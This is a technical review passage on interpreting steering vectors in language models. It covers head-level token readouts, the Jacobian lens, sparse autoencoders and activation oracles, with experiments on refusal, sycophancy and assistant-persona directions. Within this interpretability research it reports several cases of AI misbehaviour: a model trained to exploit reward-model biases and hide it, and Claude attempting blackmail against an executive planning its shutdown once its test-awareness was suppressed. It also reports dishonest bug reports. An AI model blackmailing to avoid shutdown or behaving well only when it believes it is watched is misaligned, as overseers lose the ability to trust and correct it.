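These are the best lists, however. One of the Llama heads that the paper presents as meaningful starts with "Rif", "forfeiture", "Pent" and "youth", and another with "reading", "Reading" and "Wein". The paper's figures show only selected tokens, and it prints full lists for only five of Gemma's 88 heads from the steering layer onward and six of Llama's 384. The researchers picked heads by their importance to steering, so the choice isn't arbitrary, but readers can't tell how readable a typical head is.

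Summing over all heads avoids having to choose among them, but the results are less convincing. For the Gemma vector, the sum's top twenty tokens are mostly punctuation and programming terms, though they include "sickening" and the Chinese for "sorry". Llama's list is somewhat better and includes "unlawful" and "safer". The sum weights all heads equally, so a weighted sum might give clearer results.

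In Qwen, the raw vector was already readable, and the sum over its heads gives a similar list, with "illegal", "legality" and "unlawful" near the top. For two of the six Qwen heads in the paper, the researchers reversed the sign of the steering value vector before projecting it. They did the same for a Gemma head in layer 17, whose list was incoherent before the reversal and contained words about harm after it. That Gemma head works against the steering, so they conclude that it removes these concepts. This is reasonable, but allowing both signs gives each head two chances to produce a list that looks meaningful.

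### Whether the words come from the vector or the head

A head can only write certain directions, whatever its input. Suppose a head's OV matrix had rank one, so that $W_{OV} = a\,b^\top$ for two columns $a$ and $b$. Its steering value vector would then be

$$(g \odot v)\,a\,b^\top$$

which is a number times $b^\top$. If $b$ happened to read as "forbidden", every steering vector would produce that word through this head, with at most a change of sign. A vector for formality would do just as well as one for refusal.

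Real heads are less restricted. In Llama 3.2 3B, a head's output can vary in 128 of 3,072 dimensions, so it does depend on the input. But a few of these dimensions may dominate, and a head that mostly writes words about prohibition could do so for many unrelated input vectors.

In the paper's comparisons, Gemma's head 1 in layer 16 gives synonyms of "forbidden" for all three kinds of refusal vector, despite their low cosine similarities. The vectors may share a component that this head picks out, or the head may produce these words for almost any vector. A head in layer 25 gives words about harm for the contrastive and preference vectors, but none appear in the top 100 tokens for the next-token vector, so at least that head's words must depend on the vector.

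The missing control is to pass random vectors, and vectors for other behaviors, through the same heads. If a random vector gave "forbidden" as often as a refusal vector does, the list of words would describe the head and would not be a translation of the refusal vector, though it would still make the head write those words more strongly.

If the words do come from the vector, its readout may be incoherent because the vector mixes several meanings, which different attention heads then separate. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) offers some support for this. It splits contrastive vectors into parts with more consistent meanings and finds that a vector for unsafe content contains directions for rejection.

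The words also reflect only the direct path from each head to the output. After the Gemma head in layer 16 writes a vector that reads as "prohibition", nine more layers can still change its effect. Refusals usually open with something like "I cannot", but most of these heads promote other words.

### Blocking one route at a time

Cheng and colleagues also blocked different parts of the contrastive vector's effect during steering. To block changes in which tokens the heads attend to, they ran the unsteered model on the text so far for each new token and used its attention weights in the steered run. They blocked changes in what the heads copy in the same way, by restoring the unsteered values. In two narrower tests, they subtracted the vector only from the input to the heads' values, which removes the steering value vectors, or only from the input to the MLPs.

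The table shows the loss in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for inducing refusals of harmless requests and the second is for suppressing refusals of harmful ones.

| What they blocked | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where heads look (QK) | 3 / 6 | 11 / 15 | 5 / 13 | 8.83 |
| What heads copy (OV) | 57 / 74 | 96 / 60 | 47 / 50 | 64.00 |
| Steering value vectors | 35 / 60 | 86 / 38 | 17 / 46 | 47.00 |
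| Vector's direct input to MLPs | 29 / 23 | 50 / 76 | 60 / 33 | 45.17 |

The paper gives the averages as percentages, such as a drop of 8.83% for QK, but they are percentage-point differences between success rates. As shares of the full steering effect, they are about 10%, 72%, 53% and 51%. These don't add up to 100% because the routes interact. For example, an MLP's output also depends on the output of steered heads.

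The small QK effect is partly expected. The attention score between two positions is the product of a query and a key, and adding $v$ at every position introduces three new terms. Leaving aside normalization and positional encoding, two of these terms are the same for every position the head can attend to, so they cancel when softmax converts the scores to weights. Only the term that combines $v$ in the query with the original key remains. The other two would not cancel if $v$ were added at a single position. The results also don't extend to vectors added directly to the queries. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that these do redirect attention, with some loss of the model's general abilities.

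Steering still affects the frozen attention weights indirectly, through the generated text. Once the steered model generates "I cannot", the unsteered model also receives those tokens as input, and they affect its attention weights.

The steering value vectors clearly matter, which makes their readouts more interesting. But the test removes all of them, including those whose token lists are meaningless. Removing only the few whose lists suggest prohibition and, separately, an equal number of the others would show whether the readable ones are responsible for the effect.

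The MLPs are the main gap in this account. About half of the most important edges lead into them, and in two of the six comparisons, removing their direct input is more damaging than removing the steering value vectors. Cheng and colleagues did not examine what the MLPs write. This is harder to study than what attention writes because an MLP is nonlinear, so its output for a given steering vector also depends on the prompt, as it does for the neuron in the four-coordinate model. A list of tokens computed from only the vector and the weights can't show that dependence.

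### Vectors trained for reasoning

Sinii and colleagues found a similar pattern for their reasoning vectors, although they traced only the last block. They took the vector trained just before that block and added it to the query, key or value input of one attention head at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding it to any single head's query or key had little effect on accuracy. Adding it to the values of one head, while the rest of attention ran without it, recovered the vector's full accuracy gain.

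Their explanation uses a simpler version of the derivation above. They ignore the normalization, so the head adds exactly $v W_{OV}$ at every position, because the attention weights sum to one. This is equivalent to adding a fixed vector after attention, just before the MLP. Consistent with this, a vector they trained directly at that point worked as well as the original. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less clear. About 70% of the gain remained when the vector skipped attention, but no single head accounted for the rest.

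Another result from Sinii and colleagues shows that ignoring the normalization is not always safe. Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model reached an average accuracy of only about 21%, compared with 36% and 38% at the layers on either side. They traced the problem to the normalization at the start of layer 25, and training a vector just after that normalization largely restored the accuracy. A direct readout of $v$ would not show that a later layer barely responds to it.

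Neither set of experiments settles how general these routes are. Sinii and colleagues studied vectors that improve math answers, and traced them component by component only at the end of the network. Cheng and colleagues steered in the middle layers, as most researchers do, but tested only refusal.

### Sycophancy and late refusal vectors

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) used the same kind of tracing for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested the circuits on separate questions. For each behavior, about 4% of the later edges carried most of the steering effect. Steering away from sycophancy lowered the model's average score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100. The score was 39.4 when only the circuit's edges carried the steering, and 79.7 with a random circuit.

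They also tested whether a vector that controls a behavior is the one the model normally uses. They ran the model with an instruction to be sycophantic, then replaced parts of its activations with those from a run with the opposite instruction. Replacing only the component along the sycophancy vector removed 30% of the model's shift toward sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that component removed 49%, and replacing the whole activation removed 81%. Most of what makes the model sycophantic under instruction therefore lies outside the vector, so even a perfect description of the vector would not explain it.

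Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled the earlier edges that build up the refusal component, then restored that component alone. This recovered 94% of the lost refusal signal at the end of the prompt. Refusal may therefore be unusually easy to explain with a single vector. The researchers traced edges rather than words, so it remains unknown whether attention heads turn a sycophancy vector into readable tokens.

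A refusal direction near the end of a network can be readable without using any attention head. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied questions that Qwen3-1.7B can't answer, which it sometimes refuses and sometimes gets wrong. The top ten tokens for a last-layer direction that separates refusals from wrong answers are all forms of "as". The model's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

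Adding this direction once, just before the answer, made 97% of the wrong answers open with a typical refusal word, but only 30% became refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to start with such a word, without changing its activations, led to refusals about equally often. The readout correctly predicts the first word, and that word seems to account for the direction's whole effect. Cheng and colleagues' vectors act at every position and from much earlier in the network. They produce refusals far more reliably, even when their top tokens are "istan" and "nowhere".

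## Splitting a direction into a part that can be put into words and a remainder

Tracing a refusal vector head by head produces hundreds of word lists and leaves out the MLPs. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a single matrix per layer to approximate everything the later layers do with a vector. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens lets researchers split a vector into a small part made of word directions and a large remainder. When a vector represents a concept, the small part has most of the effect on what the model says about that concept. There is much less evidence about which part controls behavior.

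### The averaged derivative

A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. The Jacobian that relates the two changes differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

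They compute and apply it in four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
2. Work backward from the final residual stream to get the derivatives at every layer.
3. Average over starting positions, later positions and passages, which gives one square matrix per layer.
4. Multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and read the result as with the logit lens.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer $\ell$ that, on average, most raises the score of one token, either immediately or later in the text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes this vector as the token's row of $W_U$ pulled back through $J_\ell$. One reads a steering vector by taking its dot product with every J-lens vector and sorting the results.

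Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The J-lens adds the average first-order effect of the indirect path, including effects on later words.

A derivative from a single prompt mixes a direction's general tendency to produce a word with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep the general tendency. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the average favors directions whose effects are both strong and consistent across positions and contexts. For example, if a direction raises "sorry" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect on the word is zero.

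Averaging across positions could be a serious problem for behavioral vectors, which often act only in certain situations. Suppose a refusal vector raises "sorry" by 2 when a user has just made a request and does nothing elsewhere. If one position in a hundred follows a request, the average effect is 0.02. Gurnee and colleagues used text resembling pretraining data, which presumably contains few conversations with an assistant. They found no meaningful gain from restricting the text in various ways, but they judged the lens by how well it recovered concepts, not behaviors.

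The average also covers effects on at most the next 127 tokens. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyze the J-lens as an expectation over future outputs and find that it consists largely of short-horizon predictions. A vector that changes the course of a long answer without affecting the next few words would get a low score.

For concepts, the correction works well. On a two-step question, the J-lens lists "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths of Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also lists "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" lower down. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output, goes straight to "red". Removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept also changes the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction that either of the other lenses gives for it.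 The J-lens outperforms both with as few as 10 passages.

In one test involving a disposition, they examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to hide this from users. The J-lens often ranks "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens at the start of the model's answers, even to simple arithmetic questions, while the logit lens lists neither. These are readouts of activations, though, and the researchers did not extract a vector for the hidden objective or steer with one.

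### J-space and the remainder

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, and together they usually span it. When they do, any vector can be written as a combination of them, so being such a combination doesn't distinguish one vector from another. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space more narrowly, as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. They usually allow at most 25, about as many as they found active at one time.

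To split a vector, they use an algorithm called gradient pursuit. It picks the J-lens vector that best matches the part still unexplained, readjusts the weights of all the vectors picked so far, and repeats until it has $k$ of them. Their weighted sum is the J-space part, and whatever is left is the remainder:

$$v = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, v_{t_i}}_{\text{J-space part}} + \;r, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

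The split separates the part of a direction that a short list of words can approximate from the part that would need a long list. The remainder $r$ can still have sizable dot products with thousands of J-lens vectors that the algorithm didn't pick, and raising $k$ moves more of $r$ into the J-space part.

### What each part does to the model's reports

For the splitting experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built a concept vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, then subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. When they split each vector with $k = 16$, the J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance (its squared length).

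They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it in one word. While it did so, they swapped the vector for its chosen item with the vector for another item. A swap counted as successful if the new item entered the model's top five outputs. Swapping only the J-space parts worked in 59% of trials, swapping only the remainders in 5%, and swapping pure J-lens vectors in 88%.

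In a second test, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. The model named the concept nearly as often when they added the J-space part as when they added the pure J-lens vector. It rarely named the concept when they added the remainder, even at several times the strength.

The 6 to 7% share is hard to interpret because random vectors have a share too. By the same rough estimate as for top tokens, the 16 best-matching tokens would capture about 6% of a random vector in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 tokens, or 3% with 8,192 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted what random directions capture when they measured the J-space share of ordinary activations, but they don't describe doing this for the concept vectors. The evidence that the J-space part matters comes from the swaps.

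The swaps are also hard to interpret because the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so scaling it up makes it roughly four times as long. The result shows that the J-space part has a far stronger effect for its length, but not how much each part contributes when someone adds the whole vector. One likely reason for the stronger effect is that MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions.

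The remainder's small effect might also pass through J-space, if later layers detect the concept and write it back as a word direction. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the remainder swaps while holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run. The remainder's effect on naming fell to zero.

This outcome is almost guaranteed in the naming test because the researchers clamped every layer. In the last layers, the J-lens vectors nearly coincide with the rows of $W_U$, so holding a word's coordinate fixed there largely fixes the word's score. The model could then hardly name the word, however it had arrived at it.

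A test with two-step questions avoids this problem because the answer is a different word from the concept. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, so the model must infer "spider" without writing it. For 90 such questions, Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for the unspoken concept from other prompts that imply it, then split the vector with $k = 25$. The J-space part held 10 to 15% of the variance.

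| Successful swaps | Pure J-lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item (in top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering a two-step question (top answer) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The remainder has a considerable effect on two-step questions, and most of that effect disappears when the researchers clamp the unspoken concept. This is much better evidence that later layers convert part of the remainder into word directions before using it. If later layers do the same with a behavioral vector, the vector could have an unreadable remainder at the layer where researchers add it and readable effects in later layers. The refusal vectors that map to words about prohibition after passing through an attention head may be an example.

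### Tasks that bypass the word directions

Some model behaviors seem not to depend on J-space at all. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" in the question that followed. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's presence in the readout doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task.

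This result is important for behavioral vectors because writing in Spanish is closer to a behavior than naming Spanish is. However, the swap covered only the question, so later layers could still get the language from the passage, which remained in unaltered Spanish.

A second experiment closes that gap by making the swap at every position. The model continued text with lines of roughly equal length and broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. Yet number words were essentially absent from the readouts, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readouts, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

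The model can evidently use a quantity without representing it in the form used to name it. If a disposition such as flattery works the same way, both the logit lens and the J-lens could miss it. No one has shown that it does, and a finding about character counts is weak evidence about a social behavior.

Removing much of J-space also has selective effects. Gurnee and colleagues erased the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but did badly on two-step questions and at writing sonnets. Its descriptions of experience, whether its own or a fictional person's, remained fluent but became detached and mechanical. This change in manner shows that at least some behavior depends on word directions.

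### Tests on behavior

Naming a concept in response to a "Tell me about" prompt is very different from flattering a user. A direct test of behavioral steering would split a sycophancy or refusal vector into its J-space part and the remainder, steer with each part at its natural length and again with both scaled to the same length, and measure the model's behavior. None of the experiments here does this, although several come close.

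Gurnee and colleagues changed Sonnet 4.5's behavior by removing the J-lens directions for particular words from its activations. They used a staged scenario in which the model can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The unmodified model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13. The model apparently behaved well partly because it detected that the scenario was a test.

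The removal may have worked partly by changing the model's written reasoning, which affects what the model does next. The share of runs in which that reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%. The researchers would need to separate the effect on the written reasoning from the effect on the model's internal assessment of the situation.

They also trained the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The training made the model more honest even without an interruption. In tests where it had to report on a software bug that an agent had fabricated, its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but didn't change the untrained model's score. In a second test using role-plays that called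 for deception, the removal undid only part of the improvement.

This is strong evidence that directions readable as words can control a model's behavior. The case was favorable, though, because the researchers had instilled the behavior by training the model to talk about it. A contrastive sycophancy vector comes from flattering answers, which need not mention flattery.

#### A follow-up on Llama

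*Models are blind outside the J-space*, Viswanath's follow-up on Llama-3.3-70B, tests the remainder more directly. Viswanath trained a J-lens at layer 53 and split vectors for concepts such as "elephants" and "secrecy" into a J part and a remainder. The J part was the projection onto the $r$ strongest directions of the Jacobian, rather than a sparse sum of token vectors. Viswanath scaled both parts to the original vector's length, added each one separately, and asked the model what it noticed. With $r = 2{,}000$, the model named the concept 80% of the time when the J part was added and never when the remainder was.

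With six concepts and $r = 200$, the model was more likely to report an injected thought from the J part than from the remainder. With 16 concepts the pattern reversed, and the model named the concept about half the time from the remainder and never from the J part. Viswanath then tried a range of values for $r$ and set the boundary at the one with the clearest separation. The result still needs to be tested on a new set of concepts with $r$ fixed in advance.

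The split at 2,000 directions is also not very selective. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so 2,000 directions would contain 24% of a random vector's squared length, compared with about 30% for the J part of the concept vectors.

Even so, the remainder raised the log-probability of the word for the concept on neutral text by an average of 13.7 to 21.1 nats, depending on the settings. An increase of 13.7 nats multiplies a probability by about 900,000, but a word that starts at one in a billion would still have less than one chance in a thousand. The model did not name the concept in any of these trials when asked about it.

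It is odd to describe this remainder as the part that can't be put into words, since it strongly promotes the right one. The split rests on an average effect for very small changes, and the additions here were large, which may account for the discrepancy. Viswanath concludes that the remainder steers the model's behavior, but the experiment measures only the probability of a word. It shows that the remainder is active, and leaves open whether it could make the model refuse or flatter. (A separate tool that describes activations in sentences identified the concept from either part.)

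#### Parts with large effects on the output

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) does measure behavior, but it splits contrastive vectors differently, into a "sharp" part, where small changes strongly affect the model's output, and a flat part, where they hardly affect it. The sharp part holds only 1 to 5% of the squared length.

One test used 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process in Linux. With strong steering along a refusal vector, a Qwen model fully refused 53% of them. With the sharp part removed from the vector, it fully refused only 6%, though many of its other answers were only partly helpful. With the sharp part alone, the two models tested refused 95 to 97% of the questions.

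As with J-space, a small part of the vector has a disproportionate effect. But the paper attributes this to sharp directions disrupting the model indiscriminately, and the test counts unwanted refusals rather than the ones steering is supposed to produce. The sharp part is also not the same as the J-space part. A direction can strongly change the output in every context but affect different words each time, in which case it would largely average out of the J-lens.

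### Removing the part aligned with tokens

Another approach is to remove the part of a steering vector that directly raises the scores of relevant words, then test whether the vector still works. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, did this for vectors that change which software tool a model calls. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the end of two or three requests. For example, subtracting the weather tool's average from the translation tool's average gives a vector that makes the model call the translation tool when a user asks about the weather.

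Wu and colleagues tested whether such a vector only promotes the name of the new tool. They built an output direction from the rows of $W_U$ for the tool names and compared it with the steering vector at each layer. Near the last layer, the output direction changed at least as many calls as the steering vector. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vector changed more calls than the output direction did.

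They then removed the parts of the steering vector along the output directions of all 15 tools and restored its original length. At the middle layer where the steering vector had its greatest advantage, 92 to 100% of the changed calls remained. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs of tools still switched. A last-layer vector can affect the output only through the direct path, so this drop is expected and confirms that the removal worked.

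The middle-layer result is good evidence that the vector doesn't need its direct projection onto the tool names, but it doesn't show that the vector has no readable content at that depth. Wu and colleagues removed rows of $W_U$, which are logit-lens directions. A middle-layer J-lens vector for the same name can point in a different direction and survive the removal. They also chose the middle layers using the same requests they tested on, although the steering vector kept its advantage at those layers on other requests. The outcome is also still a word, because the model chooses a tool by writing its name.

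Gupta (2026), in *Liar, Liar*, sets out the same kind of test for deception. The paper works out the mathematics and leaves the experiments to a separate plan. One first lists words associated with the behavior, such as "lie", "trick", "true" and "honest". Let $A$ be the matrix containing those words' rows of $W_U$, adjusted for the final normalization. The vector without its direct effect on the listed words is

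$$v_\perp = v - A^{+}A\,v$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, so that $A^{+}Av$ is the part of $v$ in the space spanned by those rows. This is the smallest change to $v$ that gives every listed word a direct score of zero. Removing all words in this way would normally leave nothing of the vector.

The test compares the behavior score $\beta$ with the full vector, the reduced vector and no vector:

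$$\rho = \frac{\beta(v_\perp) - \beta(0)}{\beta(v) - \beta(0)}$$

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time without steering, 70% with the full vector and 64% with the reduced one, then $\rho$ is (64 − 40)/(70 − 40), or 0.8. Gupta takes a value near 0 as support for the view that the vector only promotes certain words (the shallow account), and a value near 1 as support for the view that later layers use it as a representation of the concept (the deep account).

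A high value would show that steering doesn't depend on the direct path to the listed words. It could still depend on words missing from the list, which is why Gupta also proposes measuring how much $\rho$ varies between lists. Because the projection blocks only the direct path, later layers could also promote the listed words in response to $v_\perp$, so a vector with a high value could still work by making the model say "honest".

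A low value would be harder to interpret than Gupta's two accounts suggest, because Gupta's derivation shows that the removed part $A^{+}Av$ affects the output along both paths. Later layers may use a direction close to the row for "lie" to represent deception. Removing that direction would then destroy the effect even if the direct path contributed nothing. To isolate the direct path, one could add the full vector at the middle layer and subtract $\alpha A^{+}Av$ just before the final normalization. The later layers would still respond to the whole vector, but the vector would no longer push directly on the listed words.

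The test also needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. Removing 30 random directions out of 4,096 would take away only 0.7% of a typical vector's squared length, so the loss of length would be unlikely to cause a large drop in $\rho$.

For vectors with incoherent readouts, filling $A$ with J-lens vectors for the steering layer would be more informative. Removing those components would remove the average first-order effect on the listed words through all later layers. If a sycophancy vector still worked without its components for "agree", "great", "praise" and similar words, its effect would have to involve other words, effects specific to certain contexts, or responses too nonlinear for a derivative to capture.

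### Assistant-persona directions

The best example of a behavioral direction examined with the J-lens is in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026). Yoo, Rozen and Harris computed an assistant axis in each of 31 languages. Each axis is the average activation when Qwen3-32B answers as its usual self minus the average when it plays one of 30 roles, such as an alien, a genie or a soldier.

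The axes affect behavior. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, each with a prompt telling it to play an amoral chatbot. The model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of them. Steering toward the assistant end lowered this to 22.9%, and steering toward the role-playing end raised it to 57.7%.

The logit lens gives nothing interpretable in any language. For English, its top tokens include "-pill" and the Dutch and Italian words for "make" and "down". The J-lens, which accounts for the later layers, gives recognizable words for the same steering vectors. With this lens, gradient pursuit picks "recommendations" first in 15 languages, "policies" in 11, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more.

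It is debatable how well the words describe an assistant. "Recommendations" suits a system that gives advice, and "assistance" is among the top ten tokens by dot product in 21 languages. But "areas" and "activities" are each in the top ten for 23, and they would suit any expository prose. For English, gradient pursuit selects "recommendations", then a closing parenthesis with a colon, a line break, "Activities" and a Chinese character for "generation" or "substitute".

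The tokens at the role-playing end are stranger. In 27 languages they include Chinese words for "eternal", and in 28 they include German sexual vocabulary. "Eternal", "ancient" and "myth" could reflect how an angel or a genie talks, so the list may partly describe the chosen roles. The sexual terms have no evident connection to role-playing. They may be tokens that get extreme scores from many directions. Reading out random directions would test this.

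The agreement between languages is also weaker support than it seems, because the axes have an average cosine similarity of 0.743 with the English one and are bound to share some top tokens with it. The Chinese axis is among the least similar, at 0.621, and its readout is quite different. Gradient pursuit starts with "mitig" and "interven", and the ranked list for the assistant end includes "adherence" and Turkish and Spanish sexual terms. The list for the other end includes "really", "funny" and "guys".

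Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may be partly defined by following rules, which would fit "adherence". But "adherence" is one word from a noisy list, so this is only a guess. They averaged the steering results over languages, so we can't tell whether the axes with the clearest words also steer best. They also didn't split the axes, so the words could describe a part that contributes little to the change in harmful answers.

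### Concepts without a token

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection" appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. More abstract concepts may be spread thinly over many tokens, even if the model represents each concept as one direction. Gurnee and colleagues have methods for deriving vectors for longer phrases but expect that these can be improved.

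Behaviors are likely to be among the harder cases to express as tokens, because a tendency such as conceding a point when a user sounds upset has no token of its own, even if "flattery" may have one. A list of tokens also has no structure, so one with "user", "wrong" and "agree" could describe either a model that agrees with a mistaken user or one that has noticed the mistake and won't agree.

Some J-lens readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues consider this uncommon in the middle layers, but they haven't measured how often it happens. They don't know whether these readouts come from noise in the averaging, from concepts without a token or from content that people fail to recognize. An unreadable J-lens readout therefore doesn't prove that a direction has no simple verbal description, though it is better evidence of this than an unreadable logit-lens readout.

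Errors in the J-lens vectors matter even more when researchers use them to intervene. If a J-lens vector only partly overlaps with the direction the model uses, erasing it leaves some of the concept in place, and adding it introduces something unrelated. So a behavior that persists after researchers remove every relevant J-lens vector may still depend on the concepts those vectors represent.

Depth also limits the J-lens. In Claude, its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the useful range begins about 38% of the way up. The backtracking vector of Ward and colleagues comes from layer 10 of 32, or 31% of the way up. The two refusal vectors with incoherent logit-lens readouts come from 43% and 58%. If Llama and Gemma have similar ranges, the J-lens has a reasonable chance of making the refusal vectors readable but probably wouldn't help with the backtracking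 vector.

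## Describing a direction in sentences or learned features

The J-lens, like the logit lens, returns only single tokens. Other methods describe a vector with learned features, sentences or a newly trained word. Sentences can express much more than single tokens, but a language model can write a plausible description of any vector, even a random one, so a fluent description may come from the describing model's expectations rather than from the vector.

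### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the vocabulary with its own set of directions, called features. An encoder turns an activation $a$ into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(a) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so they could in principle use an SAE to describe a steering vector as a short list of labels.

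Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why passing a steering vector directly through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to describe it. They computed a contrastive vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 prompt pairs in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They then encoded this vector and a vector of zeros with a public SAE for layer 14, where the corrigibility vector steered best. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both vectors.

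| Feature | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A vector of zeros has no content, so these strengths must come from the encoder's bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$. Activations at this layer contain components that are present whatever the text, and one of them is strongly negative along feature 4888. The SAE learned a bias of 86.20 that cancels this component and keeps the feature near zero on ordinary text. A contrastive vector is the difference between activations that both contain the component, so the subtraction removes it. Without the component to offset it, the bias makes the feature look strongly active. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, which makes the bias matter more, but lengthening the vector doesn't restore the missing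 component.

The SAE also cannot represent negative amounts of a feature. Among the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigible answers. The vector should have negative amounts of these features, but the encoder can only give them a strength of zero. (About half would be expected by chance, and the count ignores the size of the differences.) A negative amount of one feature can also show up as a positive amount of another. The vector points away from feature 14004, which has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 3517, so the encoder activates feature 3517 even though it rarely fires on either set of prompts.

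Rebuilding the vector from its features and steering with the result can reveal a bad decomposition. Earlier studies cited by Mayne and colleagues did this and found that the rebuilt vectors often lost the original's effect. Removing features that seemed irrelevant sometimes improved the steering.

Two alternatives from the same year keep the SAE's features but compute their strengths differently. One uses gradient pursuit, the algorithm that also picks J-lens directions, and the other adjusts the strengths by further training. Both avoid the bias problem, but Mayne and colleagues say these methods still have to handle negative strengths. They proposed encoding the activations from the two sets of prompts separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. The SAE would then receive only ordinary activations, and negative differences would be preserved, but there would be two reconstruction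 errors instead of one. They left testing this to later work. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) has since split contrastive vectors into parts with more consistent meanings, but much recent work on describing activations has moved from features to sentences.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it was meant to explain. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, they add the vector $v$ to the oracle's own state $h$ at a placeholder:

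$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This is ordinary activation steering, used here to read a vector. The formula rescales every vector to the length of the state it is added to, so short steering vectors are less of a problem than for an SAE. But the oracle gets no information about the original length, and the components that subtraction removed are still missing.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant should use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. In the remaining 600,000 or so, the task was to give the words just before or after the ones that the activations came from.

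Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge. One test used versions of Gemma 2 9B whose outputs hint at a secret word but never include it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

Another test is closer to describing a steering vector. The researchers fine-tuned six models to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous sports. They ran each model and its original version on the same prompt, took the difference between their activations, and asked the oracle, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" This difference may be much like a steering vector, because Wang and colleagues had found that similar fine-tuning in Gemma amounted to adding a nearly constant vector.

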